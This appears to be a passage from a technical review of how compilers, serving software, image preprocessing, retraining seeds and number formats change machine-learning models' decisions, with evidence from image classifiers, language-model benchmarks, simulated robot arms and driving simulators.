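A compiled model that disagrees with the original on one input in 2,000 may show no disagreement in a test of 1,000 inputs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*ProCerDCL*, 2026) therefore drew random variations of each test input until they had enough evidence for a statistical bound on the disagreement rate. They compared original models with versions compiled by TensorRT and PyTorch's TorchInductor, in 840 combinations of input and compiler. In 817 combinations, the test supported a disagreement rate of at most one in 1,000. Four had a higher rate, and 19 were inconclusive. The variations included noise almost strong enough to change the model's answer, so disagreements on ordinary inputs are probably rarer.

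The team also tested two known bugs in Torch-TensorRT, the software that passes PyTorch models to TensorRT. Because of one bug, a step that should blend neighboring pixels copied the nearest pixel instead. This changed 52 of 10,000 classifications of handwritten digits, while a corrected version changed none. On noisy variations of the images, the bug raised the disagreement rate from about six in a million to 6.5%.

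The other bug changed 1,942 of 10,000 decisions by a model that classifies small photographs in half precision. When the team rewrote the affected step to avoid the bug, only three decisions differed from those of the uncompiled model. This is good evidence that the bug, rather than the number format or ordinary compilation, caused nearly all of the changes. But Li, Zhang and colleagues chose bugs that users had already reported, so the results do not show how common such bugs are.

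Sometimes a rounding difference matters only in the code that processes a model's output. An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes, keeps the one with the highest score and discards others that overlap it too much. If two boxes have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can change which one the detector keeps. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (Li, 2025) reports a case in which CPU and GPU outputs that differed by less than 10⁻⁵ led to different final boxes. Sorting the boxes by score and then by position, so that ties always resolved the same way, made the final boxes match.

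Li also compared CPU, GPU and compiled versions of models in 168 tests, each run at four tolerances. At each tolerance from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, 120 tests passed, and at 10⁻³, 124 passed. Li attributes most failures to small numerical differences, but in that case far more tests should have passed at the loosest tolerance. Reordered outputs and unsupported operations are more likely causes of many of the 44 remaining failures. The published test program also counts crashes as failures.

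### Preparing images

Before an image reaches a model, software usually decodes the file, resizes the picture and puts the color channels in the expected order. JPEG decoders can differ slightly in their arithmetic. Many JPEG files also store color at a lower resolution than brightness, and decoders can fill in the missing values differently. Decoder differences like these are probably why the five phones tested earlier fell into two groups.

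Resizing can produce much larger differences. The image libraries Pillow and OpenCV both offer bilinear resizing, but they shrink images differently. Suppose a program shrinks a 4 × 4 grayscale image to one pixel, and every row of the original image has the brightness values 240, 0, 0 and 240.

OpenCV finds the point in the original image that matches the center of the new pixel and averages only the pixels next to that point. These are the dark ones in the middle, so the result is 0 (black). Pillow averages all the pixels that the new pixel replaces, with weights of 5/24, 7/24, 7/24 and 5/24 across each row, so the result is 240 × 10/24 = 100 (dark gray).

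Each library correctly follows its own rule. The two results are close in most parts of a photograph, where neighboring pixels are similar. They differ most around fine, high-contrast details, such as a thin cable or a distant lane marking, which may disappear with OpenCV's method if they fall between the sampled points. An engineer who trains a model on images resized with Pillow and deploys it with OpenCV therefore changes the model's input.

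Color conversion can cause similar errors. OpenCV loads colors in the order blue, green, red, while Pillow uses red, green, blue. If a programmer forgets to reorder them, the model receives a red stop sign as blue. Video often stores brightness separately from color, and the formula for recovering red differs between standards. With a brightness of 100 and a red signal of 50, the older standard gives 100 + 1.402 × 50, or about 170, while the high-definition standard gives 100 + 1.575 × 50, or about 179.

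The conversion experiments do not show how often differences in image preparation change a decision. Rane prepared each image once and gave every tool the same numbers, and Li mentions mismatched resizing as a risk without measuring it. The nearest measurement comes from a Torch-TensorRT bug that copied pixels instead of blending them, which changed 0.5% of digit classifications. That bug was inside the model, and handwritten digits are much simpler than road scenes, so the figure is weak evidence about a car's camera.

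### Preparing text, and why serving programs disagree

Many language models treat a space as part of the word that follows, so a stray space at the end of a prompt can change how the software splits the text into tokens. Chat software also wraps each message in a prompt template that marks where the user's and the model's turns begin, and it may add a special token at the start of the text. Such changes to the input can alter confident answers, as blank padding did in the text classifiers that Kasa and colleagues trained.

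In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured how much the serving program matters by running five language models with five serving programs and with the widely used transformers library as the reference. They used greedy decoding, half precision, one request at a time and one type of GPU. They applied the prompt template themselves so that the programs would not add their own.

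The largest gap was 16.6 points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The team also repeated the test on a second type of GPU:

| Serving program | Accuracy on an H100 | Accuracy on an L40 |
|---|---|---|
| transformers | 78.47% | 78.01% |
| vLLM | 78.32% | 78.54% |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | 78.24% |
| SGLang | 78.24% | 78.92% |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 73.31% |
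| Ollama | 61.87% | 61.71% |

Switching GPUs changed each score by less than 0.7 points. On the H100, the first four programs scored within 0.23 points of one another, so the gap between programs came almost entirely from LMDeploy and Ollama.

Both programs added a start-of-text token despite the team's attempt to control the prompt. Removing it raised LMDeploy's score to 78.24%, in line with the first four, and Ollama's to 69.22%. Turning off Ollama's default repetition penalty of 1.1, with the extra token still in place, raised its score to 73.54%. The published results do not include a run with both changes, and the two gains may overlap, but their sum is large enough to explain Ollama's gap. Ollama also read the weights from a different file format, GGUF, but this is unlikely to be the main cause, because llama.cpp used the same format and scored almost the same as transformers.

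A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, typically by dividing positive logits by the penalty. This can cause errors in mathematics, where a solution often has to repeat a number. If the right digit has already appeared and has a logit of 20, a penalty of 1.1 lowers it to about 18.2. A wrong digit that has not appeared and has a logit of 19 then becomes more likely than the right one. The change of 1.8 is more than 100 times the gap between neighboring half-precision numbers of that size.

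The numerical differences between programs had smaller and less consistent effects. Prefix caching, for example, saves time by reusing earlier work on a prompt, but it can change the order in which numbers are added. Turning it off changed GSM8K scores by about one point at most. On GPQA, a set of 198 science questions, turning it off raised the DeepSeek model's score with Ollama by 3.54 points, a net gain of only seven questions. With llama.cpp, the same change lowered the model's score by one question.

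*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that replacing only the attention code in one serving program changed the output for 39% to 55% of prompts. Readers of research often cannot check for such effects. Pape and colleagues found that only 36% of 2,257 recent papers that ran language models locally without releasing code named the serving program.

These experiments show that bugs and differing defaults change decisions and scores much more than rounding does. The evidence is strongest where researchers removed a suspected cause and most of the difference disappeared, as with the start token and the half-precision compiler bug. Rounding differences are more common because they can arise whenever the order of arithmetic changes, whereas a bug or default affects only people whose software contains it. Converting a model to 8 bits is a separate kind of change because it deliberately alters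 the weights. It can change several percent of decisions even when every tool works as documented.

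## Experiments that retrain the model with other data, order or seeds

Retraining a model usually changes all of its weights, even if the design, the data and the settings stay the same. The new version may be as accurate as the old one but give different outputs in many individual cases.

### Churn between two trained versions

Churn is the probability that two trained versions of a model disagree on an input (f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x)). For more than two versions, it is the average over all pairs. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues introduced the term in *Launch and Iterate* (2016). Ideally, every changed prediction in a new version would be an improvement, but in practice many of the changes are gains and losses that cancel out, which they call unnecessary churn.

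Two models that are each 95% accurate can disagree on up to 10% of inputs, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree and each is wrong on 5% of inputs. This disagreement rate, called churn, reaches 10% if the models never fail on the same input and is zero if they make exactly the same mistakes.

If a training method is calibrated, the expected churn equals the error rate, which here is 5%. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, gives a short proof of this result, which he credits to Jiang and colleagues. Suppose engineers train a cat detector many times with different seeds, and a share q of the trained models label certain photographs "cat". The training method is calibrated if a share q of those photographs really show cats. Two of the models disagree on such a photograph with probability 2q(1 − q). A single model wrongly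 answers "cat" with probability q(1 − q) and wrongly answers "not cat" with probability (1 − q)q, so its chance of error is also 2q(1 − q).

### Uniform stability

Churn is measured on models that have already been trained, whereas uniform stability limits in advance how much a change in the training data can change a model's loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) studies this property. A learning method is uniformly stable with constant β if replacing any one training example changes the loss on any input by at most β. In symbols, |ℓ(h, z) − ℓ(h′, z)| ≤ β for every example z, where h and h′ are models trained on two data sets that differ in one example.

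*Chapter 11 Algorithmic Stability*, a set of lecture notes, gives β = C²/(λn) for a family of methods that penalize complicated models, where n is the number of training examples, λ is the strength of the penalty, and C is a constant. If C²/λ is 10, a model trained on 10,000 examples has a β of 0.001, so replacing one example hardly changes any loss. Replacing all 10,000 could change a loss by up to 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. More data would not lower that limit, because n cancels. A small β therefore guarantees little about how much a loss could change when the model is retrained on an entirely new sample.

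A small change in loss can also flip a close decision. Suppose a car brakes when the model's score is positive, and the loss is 1 minus the score when braking is correct. If the score falls from 0.0004 to −0.0006, the loss rises by only 0.001, but the car no longer brakes. The formula also relies on the training problem having a single best solution, which is generally not the case for networks with several layers.

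### Hardware noise with every seed fixed

Rounding noise from the equipment is the smallest cause of differences between retrained models. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier 16 times on the same type of GPU with the same software, and fixed every seed so that all runs had the same starting weights and random choices. Accuracy still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2% overall, and from 38.1% to 90.5% on photographs of camels. The camel figures would fit a test with only 21 camel photographs, of which the worst run got 8 right and the best got 19, so as few as 11 photographs could account for the range.

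Of the 901 researchers and engineers whom Pham and colleagues surveyed, 83.8% were unaware or unsure that software and hardware alone could make identical training runs differ.

In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured both accuracy and churn, the share of test examples on which two models disagree. They trained ResNet-50 five times under each condition on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they fixed every seed and left only the equipment's noise, pairs of models disagreed on 14.68% of test photographs. When they removed that noise and varied the seeds instead, pairs disagreed on 14.89%. Accuracy alone would have revealed almost none of this disagreement, since its standard deviation was only 0.05 points in the first case and 0.10 in the second.

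One unstable operation is enough to make training runs diverge. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility* (2024) reports 1,000 training runs in which one such operation was the only source of variation. After ten passes through the data, no two models had the same weights. Models with different weights can still make the same decisions, so this result is weaker evidence of changed behavior than a measurement of churn would be.

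Some differences between chips in training are systematic rather than random. *Impact of GPU uncertainty on the training of predictive deep neural networks* (2021) compares four CPUs and eight GPUs. One of the networks, which predicts video frames, learned much more slowly on the CPUs. The paper suggests that GPU hardware can speed up learning through an unknown mechanism. A software difference is a more likely cause, since there is no obvious reason why rounding noise would help learning on one kind of chip more than on another.

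### How one changed bit grows

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, explain why a tiny difference in training can have a large effect. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. For each source of randomness, they trained 100 models that differed only in that source. They then trained another 100, each with one randomly chosen weight changed by the smallest amount that single precision allows.

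| What varied between trainings | Churn | Standard deviation of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 10.7% | 0.23 |
| Order of the training data | 10.6% | 0.25 |
| Random cropping and flipping of training images | 10.7% | 0.23 |
| Noise in NVIDIA's neural-network library | 10.5% | 0.22 |
| All of these together | 10.7% | 0.26 |
| One bit of one starting weight | 10.6% | 0.21 |

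In one pair of runs, the changed bit made accuracy differ by 0.18 percentage points after the first pass through the data, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. The gap then narrowed, and after 500 passes the two models scored 90.0% and 90.12%. However, models trained this way typically disagree on about one image in ten.

Each training update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced, so a small difference in the weights changes the next update, which changes the weights further. In a linear model, which has no hidden layers, training moves every run toward the same best solution, and changing a single bit in the weights altered no test predictions. Adding one hidden layer made the final accuracy vary.

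Churn from different sources does not add up, because any source that changes a weight even slightly sets off the same growth in the differences between runs, and a second source adds little. Fixing the starting weights while leaving the data order random therefore barely reduces churn. Keeping the runs identical early in training does not help much either. When Summers and Dinneen let runs vary only after the first 50 passes through the data, final accuracy varied nearly as much as when the runs varied from the start.

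The classifier was wrong on 10.0% of images, so its churn of 10.7% is close to what the calibration theorem predicts. On ImageNet, a larger classifier was wrong on 28.1% of photographs but had a churn of only 20.7%, so its versions shared more of their mistakes than the theorem assumes. On ImageNet too, changing one bit produced about as much churn as all the other sources. On the much easier task of reading handwritten digits, changing one bit produced 0.30% churn, compared with 0.56% for all sources together. Jordan repeated the experiment and confirmed the main result, but found that the result depends on how long training lasts.

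### Seeds and data order

A new seed can occasionally produce a very bad model. Pham and colleagues trained a small digit classifier 16 times without fixing the seed or any other source of randomness. The best run was 99.0% accurate, while four runs scored below 20%. An engineer would easily notice and discard a model that bad, but milder failures are harder to spot.

Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, looked for outliers in 186 experiments, each with 100 seeds. Models that forecast time series produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as image classifiers did. Average performance moderately predicted how much a forecasting model varied between seeds, but it did not predict this for image classifiers. Most earlier studies used between three and ten seeds, which is too few to find rare failures reliably. If one training run in 100 goes badly,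 five runs will miss the problem with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%.

Researchers disagree about whether the starting weights matter more than the data order. Of the studies that Jordan reviews, two found that the starting weights affect churn more, and another found that the data order does. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained seven extra copies of a small language model and found that the starting weights made a noticeable difference to the loss, while randomness during training had little effect. Seven runs are weak evidence, and Thomas measured average loss, which can hide changes in individual predictions. In Summers and Dinneen's language-model experiment, varying the starting weights gave the same churn (17.3%) as varying the random operations during training.

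The order of the training data can change the trained model through rounding alone. Zhuang and colleagues trained models on TPUs, which repeat the same calculation exactly, and put all 50,000 training images into a single batch. The algorithm adds up the corrections from every image before changing any weights, so shuffling the batch should mathematically have no effect. The trained models still differed, because the chip added the corrections in a different order and so rounded the sums differently.

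### Policies that generate their own training data

In reinforcement learning, a model learns control by trial and error, and its actions determine what training data it sees next. Any difference between two runs therefore also changes the data. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this in models that learned to play the video game Breakout. Noise from the GPU had little effect early in training. Later, slightly different policies led to different games, which pushed the policies further apart. Fixing the starting weights was the only single measure that seemed to have a lasting benefit, and even that did not reduce the variation much. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but a 2018 experiment on a video game gives little idea of how large the effect would be in a modern robot.

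Developers now use reinforcement learning on large language models too, often with one program to generate answers and another to compute the updates. Yang and colleagues point out that if the two programs calculate different probabilities for the same token, training no longer optimizes the intended objective. Suppose both programs use the same weights, but the first gives a token a probability of 0.020 and the second gives it 0.022. The update depends on the ratio of the second probability to the first, which should be 1 but is 1.1, so a rounding difference affects the update as if the model had changed.

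### New samples from the same source

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured the churn between models trained on different samples from the same source. They drew ten bootstraps from each of nine chemical datasets and trained a small network on each bootstrap. A bootstrap is a random sample of the same size as the original dataset, drawn with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. The table shows five of the nine datasets.

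| What the model predicts | Training examples | Accuracy | Average accuracy gap between two versions, in points | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a drug injures the liver | 304 | 72.4% | 4.1 | 16.8% |
| Whether a molecule blocks an enzyme | 968 | 77.9% | 1.8 | 16.1% |
| Whether a porous material withstands heat | 1,251 | 71.8% | 1.5 | 21.8% |
| Whether a drug reaches the brain | 1,300 | 86.7% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
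| Whether a molecule causes mutations | 4,658 | 77.9% | 1.6 | 15.2% |

Churn was 3 to 14 times as large as the gap in accuracy. The largest data set did not have the lowest churn, so adding a few thousand examples does not necessarily reduce it.

Researchers often use models to choose which molecules to make next. In these experiments, the choice depended heavily on the training sample. The top-ten lists from two versions of a model trained on different samples shared, on average, between less than one candidate and about seven, depending on the data set.

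Each retraining also used a new seed, which could have caused some of the churn. Prastalo and Jablonka averaged five networks trained on the same bootstrap with different starting weights, but this did not reliably reduce churn. Averaging five networks trained on different bootstraps cut it by 40% to 54%. This suggests that the choice of examples probably mattered more than the seed in these small data sets.

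Bootstraps could give a higher or lower churn figure than independent samples would. Each bootstrap contains only about 63% of the original examples, so the model has less to learn from, which probably raises churn. Any two bootstraps also share about 40% of the original examples, which probably lowers it.

Prastalo and Jablonka cite a similar result from medicine. Riley and Collins (2023) retrained clinical risk models on 1,000 bootstrap samples and found that individual patients' estimated risks varied considerably. In theory, some training methods should produce more consistent models. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) studies when models trained on independent samples will approximately agree on most inputs. According to the paper, models can disagree even with the same data if training involves chance and has several possible solutions.

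### Different sources and labeling rules

*Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) compares three firms' models for predicting how likely a job applicant is to stay if hired. Given the same applications, the models produced different rankings and probabilities. The paper offers two possible reasons: the models may rely on different parts of the assessment, or the same score may really be associated with staying longer at one firm than at another. If the second is true, forcing the models to agree would make them worse.

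Different labeling rules can make even perfect models disagree. Suppose 3% of the objects in a test are cyclists, which one team labels as pedestrians and another as vehicles. Two models that each follow their own team's rules without error will disagree on 3% of objects. The 10% limit on disagreement between two 95% accurate models no longer applies, because it assumes that the same answers are correct for both. High churn between models from different sources therefore does not show how much of the difference is due to chance, different populations or different definitions.

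### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently in use. The usual test cannot show which of these models will work best in new conditions. For example, two models might recognize cows equally well in photographs of fields, one by the animal's shape and the other partly by the grass. The second would be more likely to fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

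Jordan trained 1,000 ImageNet classifiers that differed only in seed and estimated how much their true accuracy varied, excluding the effect of which images were sampled for the test. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on photographs like those in training, 0.071 on a newer set that other researchers had collected to match the original, and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects, more than seven times the first figure. The models therefore differed in how well they handled sketches, in ways that were almost undetectable on the usual test. The differences were still modest, at about one percentage point between the best and worst of 50 models.

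### Does this variation matter?

Jordan argues that most of the variation between seeds is harmless for standard image training. He trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times. Accuracy averaged 94.42% on the 10,000 test images, with 1.4 points between the best run and the worst. When he split the test images into two halves, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average by only 0.02 points on the second, so their lead on the first half was almost entirely luck. He estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points across runs.

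Errors on different test images are nearly independent across runs, so lucky and unlucky guesses cancel out over many images. One test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If the two were independent, both would be correct in 0.362 × 0.607, or about 22.0%, of runs. The actual figure was 21.8%. For a calibrated two-class model, Jordan shows that the variance of accuracy on n test examples is roughly the error rate divided by 2n. With a 5% error rate, this gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points on 10,000 examples and 0.7 points on 500, even if every version of the model is equally good.

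Jordan found exceptions besides the sketches. When he cut training from 64 passes to four, the real differences had a standard deviation of 0.52 points. He also trained two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each to detect whether two sentences mean the same thing. The real standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. Some versions of the larger model were much better than others, so an engineer who trained it only once could have ended up with a poor one.

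Work on predictive multiplicity, the existence of many equally good models with conflicting predictions, focuses on individual cases. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) treats accuracy in image classification as fairly stable and examines whether each prediction can be repeated. Jordan's data also show why this matters, because independent errors keep average accuracy stable but don't make individual predictions repeatable. If the image that only 36.2% of runs got right were one person's job application, the seed could determine whether that person got an interview.

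The two positions are compatible because one concerns the number of errors and the other concerns who bears them. An insurer that covers a large fleet may care only about the number, but an engineer who has checked a vehicle's behavior in particular situations also needs to know in which ones it fails. Suppose a model passes 990 of 1,000 scenarios, and retraining produces an equally accurate version. If churn equals the error rate, about ten results will change, and roughly five scenarios that used to pass will now fail. The earlier checks therefore no longer cover the new model.

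### Rare inputs

Jordan's results are least reassuring for rare events. Suppose one input in 10,000 shows a child stepping out from behind a parked car. A version that misses every such child and a version that misses none differ in overall accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. That is less than a third of the standard deviation that Jordan calls small, so versions with similar overall accuracy could still differ greatly in this situation. Rare situations are also often unlike most of the training data, and Jordan found real differences between versions when the test images differed from the training images.

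There is some direct evidence that error rates vary more for rare groups. Zhuang and colleagues repeatedly trained a classifier to recognize an attribute in photographs of celebrities. Men with the attribute made up 0.8% of the training photographs. Between trainings, the rate at which the model missed the attribute in men varied 4.6 times as much as the overall rate. The team concludes that randomness affects underrepresented groups disproportionately and that deterministic tools are critical for AI safety.

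Having few test examples may explain part of this, though. Zhuang and colleagues also report that accuracy on a single class varied up to 4 times as much as overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, and up to 23 times as much on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. If errors were independent, the smaller number of test images per class would alone produce ratios of about √10 (3.2) and √100 (10) for an average class. The largest ratio would be higher, because taking the maximum selects for difficult classes and, with only ten training runs, for noisy estimates. These figures therefore do not show that the models' real ability varies more on a single class than overall.

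*Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) suggests that retraining may change predictions most on atypical examples with rare features. This is plausible, but testing it well would require many examples of one rare situation, to separate real differences between versions from luck. There is good evidence that seed variation is harmless to the average accuracy of fully trained image classifiers on familiar images, but it has not been shown to be harmless for rare hazards.

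### Retraining compared with changing the machine

For image classifiers, retraining changes far more decisions than moving fixed weights to another machine. In the closest comparison, retrained versions of ResNet-50 disagreed on 14.7% of photographs even with every seed fixed. Rane's strict single-precision conversions of a trained ResNet-50 changed no decisions, and the 8-bit conversions changed only 2% to 4%. The test images and model details differed, but not enough to explain such a large gap.

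The gap between the effects of retraining and of switching machines may be smaller for language models, but the evidence is weak. One drone model with fixed weights changed 11.2% of its answers between two machines, which is close to the 10.6% churn that Summers and Dinneen found after changing one bit before training. However, the two models did different tasks, and the drone model was wrong much more often. A fair comparison would require retraining the drone model and asking it the same questions.

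Other published figures are hard to compare because they measure different things, and none of them supports the claim that changing the GPU matters more than retraining. Churn is an average over pairs of models, whereas Yuan and colleagues' divergence rates compare 12 texts at once. Among the accuracy figures, Pham and colleagues' 2.9 points is the range across 16 training runs, and a range tends to grow with the number of runs. Jordan's 60,000 runs had a range of 1.4 points but a standard deviation of only 0.15 points. The nine-point figure for language models on different hardware is also a standard deviation, but it comes from a very small test.

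## Tests on robot control, driving, medical readings and refusals

Most experiments on implementation details count changed labels, tokens or exam answers. Few test whether the change affects a robot's gripper, a car's path, a diagnosis or a chatbot's refusal of a request. The clearest example of a small numerical detail reversing a physical command comes from a simulated robot arm.

### How a wrong index reversed a gripper

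Vision-language-action models turn camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current position into a short sequence of commands. Researchers usually develop these models in PyTorch, but a robot's computer often needs leaner software. In *vla.cpp*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) present a program that runs eleven such models without PyTorch, on chips from several makers. They tested it mainly on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

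In one task, a model called SmolVLA had to place a soup container in a basket. It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts when the program computed one preliminary step in a different number format from the original software, and in 9 of 10 when the formats matched.

This step records where each part of the image belongs. SmolVLA's software cuts the image into small patches and converts each patch's coordinates into a whole number, called an index. It then uses the index to look up learned numbers that represent the patch's position. A rounding difference can push a coordinate across the boundary between two indices, so that the software looks up the numbers for a different position.

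In a hypothetical example, a patch starts at 0.1 of the image's width, the boundary between index 0 and index 1. Half precision stores 0.1 as about 0.09998, and single precision stores it as about 0.1000000015. If the program stores the boundary in double precision, the patch gets index 0 when its position is in half precision and index 1 when it is in single precision.

With the mismatched format, the position numbers had a relative error of 0.32, compared with 0.003 after the correction. The largest change in the robot's commands was about 1.97, mostly in the gripper. Many simulators use −1 to open a gripper and +1 to close it, so a complete reversal would be a change of 2. With matching formats, every command differed from the reference by less than 0.01.

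This error came from computing the index in a different format from the original software, which uses half precision, so more precise arithmetic would not necessarily have prevented it. A wide margin also offers little protection, because the network receives a different input.

Each setting had only ten attempts, but the difference between nine successes and two is unlikely to be due to luck. The 11 successes could fall among the 20 attempts in 167,960 ways, and only 920 of them split the successes between the two settings at least that unevenly. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 920/167,960, or about 0.005. The comparison covers only one of the ten tasks in its group, so it does not show how much the error lowered SmolVLA's success overall.

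A second model, GR00T-N1.6, succeeded in all ten attempts with either format, and its commands differed by only about 0.003 between the two. It blends the learned numbers for neighboring positions instead of picking one set, so a tiny change in a coordinate causes only a tiny change in the result. That probably explains its stability, although the two models also differ in their weights and design. However, in 100 attempts on the full group of tasks, GR00T-N1.6 succeeded 88% of the time with the new program and 99% in PyTorch, and the team has not found the reason.

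### How much robots' success varies between machines

When the software performs the same steps, the differences between machines can be tiny. In *vla.simd*, Nguyen, Truong and Le (2026) ran six robot models on four CPUs and checked the commands against PyTorch on between 2 and 12 observations per model. The largest difference was 8.8 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 20,000 times smaller than the gripper error, although the two studies use different units. The Intel and AMD chips returned bit-identical commands on every input tested, probably because the program adds numbers in the same order on both.

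Success rates also changed little between chips. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues ran seven models on a desktop GPU and two NVIDIA computers designed for robots, with 200 simulated attempts in each case:

| Model | RTX 3060 (desktop) | AGX Orin | Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitVLA | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 196 | 197 | Did not fit in memory |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 192 | 195 | 192 |
| Evo-1 | 189 | 191 | 195 |
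| SmolVLA | 181 | 181 | 176 |
| π₀ | 175 | 171 | 161 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 173 | 180 | Did not fit in memory |

Another possible cause of the largest drop, for π₀ on the Orin Nano, is that the robot carried out 50 commands there before taking new images, instead of 32. The other gaps are at most 3.5 percentage points, which chance could easily produce. The software versions also differed between the machines. The totals do not show which attempts changed from success to failure or the reverse, so such changes could have cancelled out, as they did in the drone test.

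Tests on a real arm were smaller. With SmolVLA running on four different machines, an industrial arm moved a cup into a basket in 15, 12, 12 and 14 of 20 attempts. It picked up and carried the cup in all 80 attempts, and all 27 failures happened when it released the cup. In the CPU study, a similar task succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts on each of two chips, one from Apple and one from AMD.

Comparisons like these need many attempts because robot models often generate commands by refining random numbers in steps, so results vary between identical tests. In *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) repeated a test of GR00T-N1.5 ten times in the same simulated kitchens. With 500 attempts per test, the success rate of one version ranged from 37.0% to 39.6%, and that of another from 19.6% to 22.6%. With only 50 attempts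 per test, the second version ranged from 12% to 28%. A comparison of two chips with 50 attempts on each could therefore show a gap of 16 percentage points even if the chip had no effect.

A large change in a command does not always cause a failure. GR00T-N1.7 normally refines its commands in four steps. When Nguyen, Ho and colleagues reduced this to one step, at least one command changed by 0.93, nearly half the change in the gripper error. The robot still succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts, compared with 98 with four steps.

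One reason may be that a robot can correct its course when it takes new images. SmolVLA succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts when it took new images after every 16 commands, but in only 19 of 50 when it took them after all 50 commands in the sequence. Opening a gripper at the wrong moment is harder to correct, because the object may already have fallen.

### Why driving simulators make a poor test of chips

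No published closed-loop driving test appears to isolate the effect of the chip model. The closest experiments either change the number format or repeat the same drive to see whether the simulator gives the same result.

CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, can behave differently when a tester reruns the same configuration, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025). *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports that fixing the seed that controls the traffic does not solve this. CARLA runs on a game engine, which *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) describes as tuned for smooth graphics rather than for repeatable runs.

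The problem also occurs outside CARLA. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 30 runs of one simulation with identical settings gave a spread of results, even without simulated sensor noise. The paper gives two main causes. The simulator's programs do not wait for one another, so the time each calculation takes affects the outcome. The program that plans the car's movements also does not always return the same solution.

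*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes similar timing effects in robot tests, where small differences pass through the control loop and can change whether the robot completes its task. Rounding can contribute too. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* that a GPU-based robot simulator can schedule operations in a different order on each run, so its simulations diverge even with a fixed seed. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its simulated driving tests gave inconsistent results.

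These timing effects complicate any comparison of chips. A slower chip delivers its steering command later, even if the command is bit-for-bit the same as a faster chip's. At 20 meters per second, a car travels one meter during an extra delay of 50 milliseconds. To isolate the effect of rounding, a test would have to pause the simulation until each command arrived, and repeat every drive on the same chip to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

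Such a test would have to be large. If a car failed on 5% of drives with one chip and 6% with another, an experiment would need about 8,000 drives on each chip to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running recorded images through both chips and comparing the commands would take less work. This would count the commands that changed, but it would not show how those changes would affect the drive.

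*Beyond Infraction Scores* compares CARLA's overall driving score with a measure of how often a driving system correctly decides whether to stop or continue. One system ranked fourth by driving score, with 71.8, but had the lowest accuracy of any system tested on the decision to stop or continue, at 0.26. An experimenter who compared two chips by driving score alone could therefore miss a change in the decision to stop.

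### What a 4-bit format did to a driving model

*Quantization-Aware Imitation-Learning for Resource-Efficient Robotic Control* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) provides older evidence that a very coarse number format can cause collisions. Park, Kim and colleagues took a small driving model trained on examples of expert driving, stored its weights and intermediate results in 4 bits, and tested it in the CARLA simulator with many pedestrians and vehicles. In four combinations of familiar and new towns and weather, the original model completed 68% to 82% of its drives. Simple rounding to 4 bits cut this to 29% to 43%.

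The team then retrained the 4-bit model in two ways. One used only examples of good driving, with the rounding included in training. The other also penalized the model when its action probabilities differed from the original model's. The table shows results for a new town in new weather. The paper does not define the unit for the last three columns, so they are useful only for comparing rows.

| Version of the model | Drives completed | Pedestrian collisions | Vehicle collisions | Red lights run |
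|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 32-bit | 68% | 0.06 | 0.89 | 1.86 |
| 4-bit, retrained on examples only | 48% | 0.74 | 1.53 | 3.24 |
| 4-bit, also retrained to match the original | 70% | 0.05 | 0.93 | 2.10 |

The 4-bit model retrained only on examples hit pedestrians about 12 times as often as the original. Also training it to match the original removed nearly all of that increase. The paper gives no collision figures for the version with simple rounding, which completed the fewest drives.

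The result also depended on traffic density. In one illustration, a 4-bit model crossed an intersection safely in moderate traffic but hit another vehicle in dense traffic, so a test in easy conditions can miss the harm.

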